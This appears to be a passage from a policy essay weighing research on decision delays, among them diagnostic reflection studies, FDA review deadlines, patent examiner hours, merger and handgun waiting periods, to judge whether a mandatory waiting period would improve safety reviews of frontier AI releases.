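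Four participants found a way round the procedure. On the 70th number, one student realised that it was possible to type only the first digit, move to the checking stage and enter the other five there. Three online workers discovered the same trick. When there was a lockout, they could use the time meant for checking to type instead. Gould and colleagues excluded all four from their analysis, which was reasonable for measuring checking but removed the clearest examples of people adapting to the rules.

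Signalmen seem to have found more inventive ways around the delay. On RMweb, a forum for railway modellers, members including The Stationmaster, John_Hughes and The Bigbee Line (2015) exchanged stories about how people got round railway safety devices. One recalled a trick with a poker that saved about a minute of winding on the Welwyn release, until engineers modified the mechanism. Another had heard that signalmen near Hull built a gadget from Meccano, a construction toy, to wind the handle very quickly, and that installers then had to mount the releases close to other equipment so that the gadget would not fit. The Stationmaster remembered seeing a crank made from signalling wire, apparently with help from a technician. These recollections from decades later can't show how common such tricks were, but they suggest that some signalmen who used the Winder regularly came to see it as two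 minutes of work to avoid.

If a waiting period starts when a company files its evaluation report, the company might file an incomplete report early and finish the tests during the wait, just as the student finished typing during the checking stage. The company would have observed the full waiting period, but reviewers would receive the real evidence only a few days before the decision. A rule could prevent this by specifying what the report must contain before the period starts, but someone would have to check that the report complied.

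### From six digits to an evaluation report

A 14-day wait is about 200,000 times as long as a six-second lockout, but the difference between the tasks may matter more. Students checking a number had the correct answer on the screen and could be certain within seconds whether the two matched. A reviewer looking for a hidden ability in a frontier model has no correct answer to compare with and no clear point at which the check is complete. The laboratory result that three seconds was about enough therefore can't be scaled up to a number of days. The result fits the idea that a pause helps until people have had time to do the check and adds little afterwards. In a safety review, that time would depend on the length of the report and the tests that reviewers want to run.

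The participants differ from safety reviewers in ways that could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Students and online workers had little reason to care about a transposed digit. A reviewer whose name will be on the decision has much more reason to care, and so might check thoroughly without an enforced pause, which would leave less for the pause to improve. Gould and colleagues suggest that motivated people could manage with shorter lockouts. However, the students in the cubicles had no competing work, and the online workers had only private distractions. Senior staff at an AI company have plenty of other work, which their managers may prefer them to do during the pause.

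The experiments better support the narrower claim that people often skip checking their work when they can proceed immediately, even if they have the chance to check it and have been told to. A minimum delay could therefore prevent the most hurried decisions, such as approving a release within hours of receiving the report, and a day or two might be enough. The experiments do not support choosing 14 days over seven, or 45 over 30.

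Gould and colleagues' method could carry over to AI companies more easily than their results. A company could prepare practice reports with known faults, such as a misstated test score or results from the wrong version of a model, and ask two comparable groups of reviewers to decide, one after two days and the other after fourteen. It could then count the faults each group found and the hours each spent. The test would still be biased towards faults that somebody thought to plant, which are probably easier to find than a dangerous ability that nobody at the company has imagined.

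## Studies of expert judgement and delays of minutes to weeks

Medical diagnosis is closer to safety review than copying six digits is, because it takes expertise and the result is harder to check. A doctor has to work out what a set of findings means, may lack the knowledge to do so, and often settles on an explanation early. Researchers who use old cases already know the confirmed diagnosis, so they can measure whether slower doctors are right more often.

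### Telling doctors to slow down

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 written cases to second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. In 2010 they told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes. In 2011 they told 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group averaged 89 seconds per case and diagnosed 45.0% of cases correctly, compared with 69 seconds and 44.5% for the quick group.

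Because the two groups sat the test in different years, they may have differed in ability. A follow-up experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions. The slow group took 73 seconds per case and the fast group 55, but accuracy again did not differ. Experience mattered much more than pace, as the emergency physicians got 71% of the cases right, compared with 43% for the residents, and were also quicker.

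These results cover only eighteen or twenty extra seconds, so they can't rule out a benefit from extra hours. The doctors could also use the time only to think. They could not order a test or ask a colleague, whereas a safety reviewer with more time can request another run of an evaluation. The experiments do suggest that a general instruction to take care, which is roughly what a waiting period conveys, does little for people who will get no more evidence.

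Norman and colleagues also found that residents took 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong than on the ones they got right. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with 117 residents, found a similar gap, with incorrect diagnoses taking 129 seconds and correct ones 115. Hard cases take more time and also go wrong more often, so the gap doesn't mean that thinking longer leads to mistakes. A long review of an AI model could likewise mean that the model was hard to review, so comparing error rates between long and short reviews would reveal little about the effect of time.

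Norman and others have since argued, in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024), that doctors make diagnostic errors because they can't call up the right knowledge, not because they think quickly. If that is also true of safety review, a company would gain more from adding a specialist in the relevant danger than from giving a generalist another ten days.

### A second look at a first answer

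Other researchers have had more success with a procedure called deliberate reflection. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, the doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected if it were right but are missing. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and makes the same lists for each.

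Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested the procedure on 36 residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated diagnoses for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they diagnosed those four again, using reflection. The maximum score was 4.

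| | Lookalike cases, quick | Other cases, quick | Lookalike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 2.03 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.03 |

The resemblance misled the second-year residents, who often gave the diagnosis they had seen before. Reflection restored most of their lost accuracy. The first-year residents did better on the lookalikes than on the other cases, which is hard to explain and may be chance, since there were only 18 residents in each year. The trial also had no group that looked at the cases again without following the reflection steps, so the improvement could have come from the second look or from the steps.

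*Think Twice*, by Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, separated the two. The researchers gave eight difficult cases to 167 physicians who had just taken the 2018 Swiss examination in internal medicine. For each case, the physicians wrote down a quick first diagnosis, then immediately returned to the case and gave a final one. The researchers randomly varied what the physicians had to do on the second look. A correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

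| Task on the second look | First score | Final score | Time on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular task | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 seconds |
| List findings in favour | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 seconds |
| List findings against | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 seconds |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 seconds |

Overall, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, so the physicians still got most of the cases wrong after a second look. Mamede and colleagues found no significant difference between the four groups and concluded that returning to the case was enough. The table only weakly supports that conclusion, since the physicians with no particular task gained least and also spent the least time. The researchers designed the experiment to detect medium-sized differences, so it could easily have missed a small one.

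Mamede and colleagues suggest that asking people to revisit an answer they have committed to makes them search for mistakes, while asking them to be careful from the outset does not. This could explain why a second look would help when going slowly from the start did not. In earlier research they cite, reflection worked only when doctors knew enough to recognise what they had overlooked and, in a study of heart examinations, only when they could go back to the patient's findings. For safety reviewers, the equivalent would be access to the test transcripts or the model as well as the company's summary.

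A waiting period lets reviewers take a second look but doesn't oblige them to. Residents at hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, made little use of a similar opportunity. Forty-seven of them diagnosed 16 cases under time pressure. A message then asked them to reconsider every diagnosis carefully, but let them decide whether to change anything. They spent an average of 97 seconds on each case the first time and 17 seconds the second time. They revised 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%, and the average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. The diagnoses they revised had been worse than the rest and did improve, so the residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong. But they left 130 of 158 completely wrong diagnoses unchanged. Half the residents could reread the full case, and they made more revisions but were no more accurate than the others.

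Two reviews of this research found modest benefits. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, estimated the effect of guided reflection at 0.38 standard deviations, which would lift a doctor of average accuracy to about the 65th percentile of doctors who did not use it. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 29 studies with 2,732 participants. After they excluded three studies that had trained participants in advance, the effect was 0.20 standard deviations, which would lift an average participant to about the 58th percentile. They found no feature of the tools or the participants that was associated with a larger improvement.

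### What a break does by itself

One hope for a waiting period is that time away from the problem will help reviewers. People often feel that a solution came to them after they put the work aside, and psychologists call such a break incubation. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, analysed 117 studies and found an average benefit of about 0.32 standard deviations. For divergent thinking, or producing many possible answers to an open question, the benefit was about 0.65.

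Part of safety review is divergent thinking, such as imagining how a criminal might get past a safeguard or which unusual situation might bring out behaviour the tests missed. A break could help with that more than with checking whether a reported score is right. But Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more after longer preparation and less when people filled them with mentally demanding work. A reviewer who reads the report on day 1, struggles with it and then has an easy week would be well placed to benefit. One who spends the wait working on another model's evaluation would benefit less, and one who first opens the report near the end would get no incubation, because they had no problem in mind to set aside.

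Dijksterhuis and colleagues proposed a bolder theory, that distraction improves difficult choices even when people don't return to the evidence. They reported that people chose better among cars or apartments after a few minutes of an unrelated task than after the same time spent thinking about the choice. They attributed this to unconscious thought, which they believed could handle more information than conscious thought.

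Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues tested this in *On making the right choice* (2015) with 399 psychology students in Amsterdam, under the conditions that supporters of the theory considered most favourable. The students saw 12 facts about each of four options. The best option had nine good features, two others had six and the worst had three. Each student made one choice after conscious thought and another after three minutes of a word-search puzzle. They chose no better after the puzzle. The researchers also reanalysed the earlier experiments and found that the positive results had come from small samples, which are more likely to produce large differences by chance. Attempts to show the effect in doctors have had mixed results, according to *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015).

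The two findings are compatible. In incubation studies, people return to the problem and try again, and the break may help them drop an approach that wasn't working. In the unconscious-thought experiments, people had a break but no second attempt. There is therefore no good evidence that putting a report aside for two weeks helps reviewers who then vote without reopening it.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also describe smaller experiments in which people needed about 30 seconds to decide. There was some evidence that they chose better when they could stop then than when they had to keep deliberating for a fixed, unnecessarily long time. The samples were small (24 to 48 people), and a result about choosing cars can't be applied directly to the choice between a two-day and a 14-day wait. Still, it is a reason to doubt that extra thinking time is harmless once people have finished thinking.

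Long waits also break work into pieces, which might cause mistakes. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments, with 150 participants in total, in which researchers interrupted doctors partway through a case. Accuracy hardly changed. In the first experiment, the interrupted group scored 0.88 on average and the uninterrupted group 0.91. But these interruptions were brief, and the doctors returned to a one-page case. Returning to a long technical report after a week on other work is a much harder test of memory.

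### Asking the same person twice

Delay helps more clearly when a reviewer has to estimate a quantity, such as the share of dangerous requests that will get past a safeguard. Part of the error is stable, because the reviewer believes something false or doesn't know something important. Another part depends on what came to mind that day. Averaging estimates from two different days can reduce this second part, but only if it differs between the two days.

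Suppose the true share is 30%. A reviewer's guesses have a constant bias of 2 points upward, plus a daily error of 8 points that is equally likely to be upward or downward. Each guess is therefore either 40% or 24%, an error of 10 or 6 points, which averages 8. If the reviewer guesses again a minute later, the same examples are still in mind and the second guess repeats the first, so averaging the two changes nothing. After several weeks, the reviewer has forgotten the first guess, and the new daily error is independent of the old one. The two guesses then have four equally likely combinations.

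| First guess | Later guess | Average | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 10 points |
| 40% | 24% | 32% | 2 points |
| 24% | 40% | 32% | 2 points |
| 24% | 24% | 24% | 6 points |

The average miss falls from 8 points to 5. The later guess is no better than the first, so a reviewer who kept only the second would still miss by 8 points on average. Even a hundred guesses would not remove the stable error of 2 points, because they would all share it.

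Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, found this pattern in real guesses. They asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for an unexpected second guess. Some guessed again immediately and others three weeks later. In both groups the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after three weeks. They estimated that a second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person when it was made immediately, and about a third as much after three weeks.

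*The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) tested the idea on a much larger scale, using 1.2 million guesses from three competitions in which people could win money by guessing a number correctly. Averaging a person's own guesses improved accuracy, and it worked better when more time had passed between them. But the average of many guesses from one person was barely better than the average of two guesses from different people. If the aim is a better estimate, asking a second reviewer for an independent figure on day 1 will usually help more than asking the first reviewer again on day 15, so the delay is mainly useful when a second qualified person is hard to find.

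### Cooling off

The best-known argument for sleeping on a decision is that anger and temptation fade with time. Economists have tested it with choices that have no correct answer, such as those in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing. People often reject low offers, even though this costs them money.

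In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) made some players wait about ten minutes before replying to an offer. Players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers without the delay and between 60% and 80% with it. In *Cooling off in negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015) tested a 24-hour delay in a large internet experiment. The delay reduced rejections when players bargained over tickets for a lottery with several large prizes, but not when they bargained over cash. Ten minutes may have been enough for anger to fade in the first study, but the second shows that a longer wait doesn't reliably have the same effect.

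The extra acceptances are not evidence of better judgement, because a player who turns down an insulting offer may be angry or may think that unfairness deserves a penalty. In a release review, a reviewer alarmed on day 5 by a test result and by the company's casual explanation of it might be ready to object. By day 19 the alarm may have faded without anyone having properly explained the result. A delay could equally calm a management team excited about a launch. The experiments give no reason to assume that the feelings a delay removes will be the ones that make a release more dangerous.

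In a field experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, described in *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova had people wait between learning their options and choosing between a smaller benefit soon and a larger one later. The wait led to more patient choices. This bears on launch pressure, since managers also have to weigh early sales against a safer product later. The comparison holds only if managers know at the start of the wait that they will be choosing between, say, a launch on day 21 and a launch on day 40 with a stronger safeguard. If they regard day 21 as settled and spend the wait preparing for it, they are no longer making a choice that the delay could affect.

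### Rereading a report after two weeks

The physicians in *Think Twice* are the closest match to a reviewer who reads an evaluation report, forms a view and rereads the report two weeks later, because they also returned to the full evidence after committing to a judgement. However, they returned within minutes, with the case fresh in their minds. The delay for Vul and Pashler's participants was closer to two weeks, but they were recalling general knowledge and had no document to reread. The ultimatum games resemble only the moment of decision, and the word-search puzzles resemble a review in which the reviewer never rereads the report.

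Two weeks should make the second reading somewhat more independent of the first, but less than it would for a guess about airports, because a view about a whole model is easier to remember, especially for someone who has defended it in a meeting. Misleading impressions can also outlast a break. Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, had 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about a disease. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, the residents scored 0.56 on cases that superficially resembled that disease and 0.70 on similar cases for which they had not read the misleading article. Six hours is much shorter than two weeks, but safety reviewers would see reminders of the company's conclusion throughout the wait.

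A review body could use these findings with little extra work. After the first reading, each reviewer would write down a provisional recommendation and a few numerical estimates, including the chance that the model has a serious flaw. Before the decision, they would reread the test results without consulting their earlier notes, list any evidence against their recommendation and anything they would expect to see but can't find, and then make the estimates again. If no new evidence had come in, the average of the two estimates would be the better guide. If a follow-up test had produced new evidence, the later estimate should replace the earlier one, because averaging would give weight to a judgement made without that evidence.

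A reviewer with 20 hours for each model might spend 14 on the first reading and six on the second, and would use part of those six relearning details that were clear two weeks earlier. Reading twice on the same day would avoid that loss but would produce two very similar judgements. The diagnosis experiments suggest that most of the benefit of a second look comes without a long wait, as the Swiss physicians improved after less than two minutes. A gap of a few days might be a reasonable compromise, but none of these studies compared a few days with two weeks.

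## Field evidence from delays and deadlines set by law

Drug approval is the routine regulatory decision closest to the review of a frontier model. A company submits its own test results and waits to launch while experts decide whether the product is safe enough to sell. In the United States, those experts work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their mistakes can take years to emerge, for example when a drug leaves the market for safety reasons or gains a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Researchers can use these later events to check whether hurried decisions turn out worse.

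The FDA had no time limits for reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates. It had 12 months for a standard drug, cut to 10 in 1997, and six for a priority drug, meaning one that treats a serious condition or clearly improves on existing treatments. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the agency promises to meet the targets for 90% of new drugs, but no law requires it to. However, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that missing the targets could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees.

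These targets are review deadlines, not waiting periods. But a waiting period also ends on a known date, and a company will probably plan its launch for that date. Evidence about behavior near a deadline is therefore relevant to the last days of a waiting period.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The targets affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month target, the approval rate among priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen to a twelfth of that peak. Approvals did not bunch this way before 1992. When the target for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, approvals began to bunch in month ten, which is strong evidence that the target caused the bunching.

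It is much harder to establish whether the drugs approved in the rush were less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before the target date with drugs approved at any other time. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a new boxed warning were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

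The FDA disputed the data and released its own counts, which cover new drugs submitted from 1993 to 2004 and safety problems through 2007.

| | Approved near the target date | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 88 | 226 |
| Later withdrawn for safety reasons | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| Later given a new boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |

Withdrawals and boxed warnings were both still more common among near-deadline drugs, but neither difference was statistically significant. If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in withdrawals at least this large about one time in five. The counts imply odds ratios of about 2.2 for withdrawals (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 7.4) and 1.4 for boxed warnings (roughly 0.6 to 3.1), well below those in the 2008 article. These intervals are wide enough that the FDA figures are consistent with deadlines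 doing no harm or a great deal of it.

With so few cases, small counting decisions matter. The antibiotic Trovan appears twice among the ten near-deadline drugs with new warnings because the FDA lists two forms of it separately. The closely related diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos received their warnings on the same day, so they are hardly independent evidence.

The individual withdrawals don't follow a simple pattern either. The painkiller Vioxx was approved three days before its six-month review deadline and withdrawn in 2004. Another painkiller, Duract, went through three rounds of review lasting nearly 28 months and was withdrawn less than a year after approval. Drugs that are hard to evaluate may need long reviews and still cause problems, just as doctors in the diagnosis experiments spent longer on the cases they got wrong.

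### Re-analysis and further objections

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered a longer period and included 337 drugs in its safety analysis. It adjusted for each drug's disease, priority status and novelty, the company's experience and the year. Near-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts and were more likely to have a dosage form discontinued, though the difference in discontinuations could easily be due to chance.

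These adjustments help rule out some rival explanations, such as the possibility that drugs for certain diseases are both riskier and slower to review. But they rely on few events. The FDA counted only 11 withdrawals in a largely overlapping set of drugs, while the 2012 model adjusted for 137 disease categories. The withdrawal estimate of 6.9 is imprecise because its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 32.

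In a published critique, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported clear errors in the 2012 data and said that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. After they corrected the data and added controls, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. In 2017, members of the same group and other colleagues examined more than 200 drugs, of which 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*). How close the approval came to the target date did not predict either outcome.

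The critics worked at the FDA, whose own performance was in question, and a study with only 11 withdrawals could easily have missed a real effect. Among 222 new medicines that the agency approved from 2001 through 2010, those approved near the deadline later had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others. But medicines in the same group that were reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. Reviewers probably finished these quickly because the evidence was straightforward, since a fast review can't itself make a drug safer. The same kind of selection could make near-deadline drugs look worse than average. Together, the studies suggest that decisions made just before a deadline are somewhat worse, but they don't show convincingly how much of the difference the deadline causes.

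Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, concluded that drugs' later safety problems did not seem detectable in the data available before approval. Their analysis used only easily counted facts, such as the number of trial patients, so a careful reader might have noticed more. But some side effects are so rare that they appear only after very many people take a drug. If a frontier model has faults that appear only among millions of users, extra weeks with the same evaluation report will not expose them, though a small first release might.

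Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when staff settle the label's warnings and instructions and may consult an outside advisory committee. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of rushing to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed after the deadlines began were less likely to go before an advisory committee, though there was weaker evidence that this was especially true of drugs approved near the deadline. For an AI release, the equivalent late work would be deciding who gets access first, which uses to block and what to tell customers. A review could reach the right verdict on whether to release a model but still get those terms wrong for lack of time.

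### Surges in December and at the end of the month

Reviewers can also rush when no formal deadline applies. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, and that those drugs later have more reported harms. December accounted for 15% of the 3,312 American approvals in their sample and 21% of the 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, when an even spread would give about 8%.

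Approvals also surged at the end of each month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the Asian countries in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had that effect elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues attribute the pattern to "desk-clearing", the wish to finish outstanding work before a break or a new period. Official targets don't explain the pattern well, because they run from the date each application is submitted and differ between countries.

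Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times, in both the United States and the European Union. The American estimate just missed statistical significance when Cohen and colleagues compared drugs for the same disease from the same year, while the European estimate was clearer. The difference was greater in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, as one would expect if heavier workloads led to hastier reviews.

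Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for disease, priority status and market size. This is evidence against the explanation that regulators leave their hardest cases until the end of the year. Cohen and colleagues also tested whether companies submit their weakest applications at times that would lead to a decision during the December rush. American drugs whose submission dates implied a December decision, whenever the decision actually came, had no more adverse reports than others.

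Some doubt remains because popular drugs attract more reports and measures of use are imperfect. The researchers also had data only on approvals, so they could not tell whether regulators also rejected more drugs to reduce their backlog. They estimated that hasty review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure assumes that the December drugs would otherwise have had an average number of adverse reports, and it counts every reported death as caused by the drug. It also leaves out patients who benefited from earlier access, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a looser review could be better overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

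One of their proposed remedies resembles a waiting period. Drugs approved during a surge would enter a "holding tank" and undergo one more evaluation, say in early January, before going on sale. The delay would apply only to decisions made when review is known to be weaker, and reviewers would use it to check those decisions again. A blanket waiting period could make review worse if it ended at a bad time. A 14-day period that began on 10 December would end on Christmas Eve, when reviewers might be especially keen to finish.

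### Fewer hours for each patent

An American patent application typically remains open for two or three years, but the examiner spends only about 19 hours on it. In their 2017 article *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman studied what happens when examiners have fewer hours per application.

The Patent Office cuts the time its examiners get per application by roughly 10% to 15% with each promotion, so a senior examiner has about half as long as one near the bottom grade for the same kind of application. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through successive promotions rather than comparing senior examiners with junior ones, because people who stay long enough to be promoted may differ from those who leave.

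After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less closely and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that the examiners were not just getting better at recognising good inventions. Greater experience explains this pattern less well than reduced time does, because experience builds up gradually, while the time allowance falls at the moment of promotion. More experience should also help an examiner find grounds for rejection faster. The comparison is still not as clean as a random assignment of hours, because promotions can also bring extra authority and a different attitude to the job.

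Patent rules help explain why examiners with less time err toward granting applications. Rejecting an application takes more work than granting it, because the examiner must find and explain a reason, such as an earlier invention that makes the new one obvious. A safety reviewer who has to prove that a model is dangerous before anyone will delay it faces the same imbalance, so having less time would probably lead that reviewer to approve more models. If the company had to prove that the model was safe, less review time could lead to more refusals instead.

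In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, a 2016 working paper, the same two researchers found that patent examiners completed nearly half of their first substantive reports immediately before a deadline, as theories of procrastination predict. Examiners did this more often once they started working from home, which fits a lack of self-control better than a sensible plan to leave work until the deadline. The main harm was further delay, because rushed first reports needed correction in later rounds. AI reviewers might have no later round before launch in which to correct rushed work.

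### Two waits that give experts time to object

American law sets a minimum wait before the first human trial of a new drug. The developer sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. It must then wait 30 days, unless the agency tells it sooner that it may begin. Reviewers can impose a clinical hold if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk or the application lacks the information needed to judge the risk. If the 30 days pass without a hold, the trial may go ahead.

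Large mergers have a similar wait under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. The companies notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. The agencies may end the wait early if they see no problem. If they have concerns, they can send a "second request" for detailed information, which they do for only a few percent of reported mergers. The companies then can't complete the deal until they have supplied the information and, in most cases, waited another 30 days. The agencies normally have to go to court to block a deal.

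In both systems, the 30 days are a minimum wait for the company and a deadline for the reviewers, who are responsible for reading the file in that time and can extend the wait if they have a reason to. A rule that only required AI companies to wait 30 days would copy the length of these waits without the features that make them useful. Early release from the wait also reduces unnecessary delay in easy cases, although it may encourage companies to press reviewers for a quick answer.

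Neither system provides much evidence about how long a waiting period should be. Every first trial faces the same 30-day wait, so there is no natural comparison group that waited ten days or sixty. A first trial also usually involves a small group of volunteers under medical supervision, and the developer must pass a far longer review before selling the drug. The clinical-trial wait is therefore more like a check before a limited pilot of an AI model than one before a public launch.

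In 2001 Congress raised the threshold for merger notification to 50 million dollars, which exempted many smaller deals. Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply. Larger deals, which companies still had to report, did not show the same change, so a general merger boom or a shift in enforcement policy is unlikely to have been responsible.

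The agencies kept their legal power to challenge small mergers, but they rarely used it once companies stopped notifying them. Companies seem to have responded by attempting deals that they would previously have avoided. Review can therefore prevent harm even when reviewers object to very few cases, because some bad proposals never reach them. The study can't show how much of this deterrence came from the 30-day wait, because the exempt companies also escaped the notice and the likely scrutiny. Requiring them to notify the agencies but letting them merge the next day might have preserved much of the deterrent effect.

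The change also shows that a rule's scope matters. If a waiting period covered only major AI releases, a company would have a reason to present a new model as a minor update or to divide one large change into several small ones.

### Waits in which nobody reviews anything

Handgun waiting periods are a test of delay that involves little or no expert judgement. Buyers in some American states must wait a few days before collecting a gun. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin compared states before and after they introduced or abolished waiting periods since 1970. They estimated that the waits reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%.

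They also examined a federal law that imposed a temporary five-day wait in 1994 on states that lacked a comparable system. State legislators had not chosen the timing, so the change was less likely to reflect local crime trends. But the law also required background checks, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to the delay.

Later studies support an effect on suicide more consistently than they support a homicide effect as large as 17%. In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (2018), Edwards, Nesson and colleagues found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by between 2% and 5%, with no statistically significant rise in suicides by other means and no significant effect on homicides. In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler studied the surge in demand for guns in late 2012 and early 2013 and found that homicide rates were about 2% lower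 in places where buyers faced a delay.

Waiting periods for gun purchases can save lives because a suicidal impulse or a burst of rage may pass within days, and a gun makes acting on it far more deadly. The buyer does not have to learn anything during the wait for it to help. A frontier model release usually follows months of planning by many people, so a few days' wait is unlikely to make the company lose interest. The comparison is closer when managers suddenly bring a launch forward because a competitor has announced a new model. A short delay could give the urge to rush time to fade, but it would not reveal a hidden fault in the model.

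Under consumer cooling-off rights, by contrast, a sale goes through unless the customer cancels it. Since the 1970s, American rules have given buyers three days to cancel certain sales made at home. For his 2014 article *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern surveyed businesses about these rights, and they reported that few customers ever cancelled. Some buyers were presumably satisfied, and sellers may not be the most reliable sources. Sovern still argued that written notices did little to protect people, and his evidence suggested that telling customers about the right aloud worked better.

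For AI, the equivalent would be a period after management decides to launch, during which a board or regulator could reverse the decision. They may not use this right if they have to take the initiative, especially if they learn about it from a line in a long document. Requiring a named person to confirm the launch at the end of the period would be more useful.

### Separating days, hours and the power to refuse

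Each of these studies compares cases that differ in more than the number of days.

| Case | What differs between the groups compared | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| FDA target dates | How close the decision was to a deadline | Easy and hard drugs take different amounts of time |
| December drug approvals | Informal pressure to finish | Use of each drug is hard to measure |
| Patent promotions | Review hours per application | Experience and authority also change |
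| Merger exemption | Notice, wait and expected scrutiny together | No separate estimate for the wait |
| Handgun waits | Days before the buyer receives the gun | Some laws also add background checks |

The patent study provides the best evidence on review hours, and it supports giving experts more of them. It doesn't support adding calendar days, since a patent application may sit unread in a queue for years. The handgun studies come closest to isolating the effect of calendar days, but they concern buyers' impulses. No study here compares short and long minimum waits for similar cases reviewed by the same experts for the same number of hours. The benefit of a minimum wait for expert review therefore still has to be inferred from separate evidence on review hours and calendar days.

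In the drug data, the effects of deadlines are hard to separate from the effects of staffing. The law that introduced deadlines also paid for more reviewers, and Carpenter and colleagues report that the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. A simple comparison of drug safety before and after 1992 would therefore mix the harm from tighter deadlines with the benefit of extra staff. Comparing near-deadline drugs with others from the same period reduces that problem. If an AI law introduced a waiting period and also paid for outside testers, the effect of the wait would be hard to isolate for the same reason.

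Unlike many AI reviewers, the FDA can also meet its deadline by declining to approve a drug and sending the application back to the company. Of the applications filed in fiscal year 2022, the FDA approved 81% of the priority ones and 52% of the standard ones in the first round of review. A company whose drug fails that round can't start selling it when the target date passes.

In the clinical-trial and merger waits, by contrast, the company may proceed if the reviewers do not respond. It is therefore essential that reviewers start early and can pause the wait when information is missing. If an AI release had a fixed 14-day wait that ended automatically, reviewers would have neither the FDA's right to withhold approval nor the merger agencies' right to more time.

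## How several reviewers change the effect

Most of the experiments so far tested people working alone, but a group usually reviews a frontier model. A second reviewer can catch what the first misses. However, each may read less carefully because the other is there, and a longer wait gives them more time to rely on each other.

### What a second reviewer can add

Suppose a model has a flaw and each of two reviewers has a 50% chance of finding it. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the pair finds the flaw 75% of the time.

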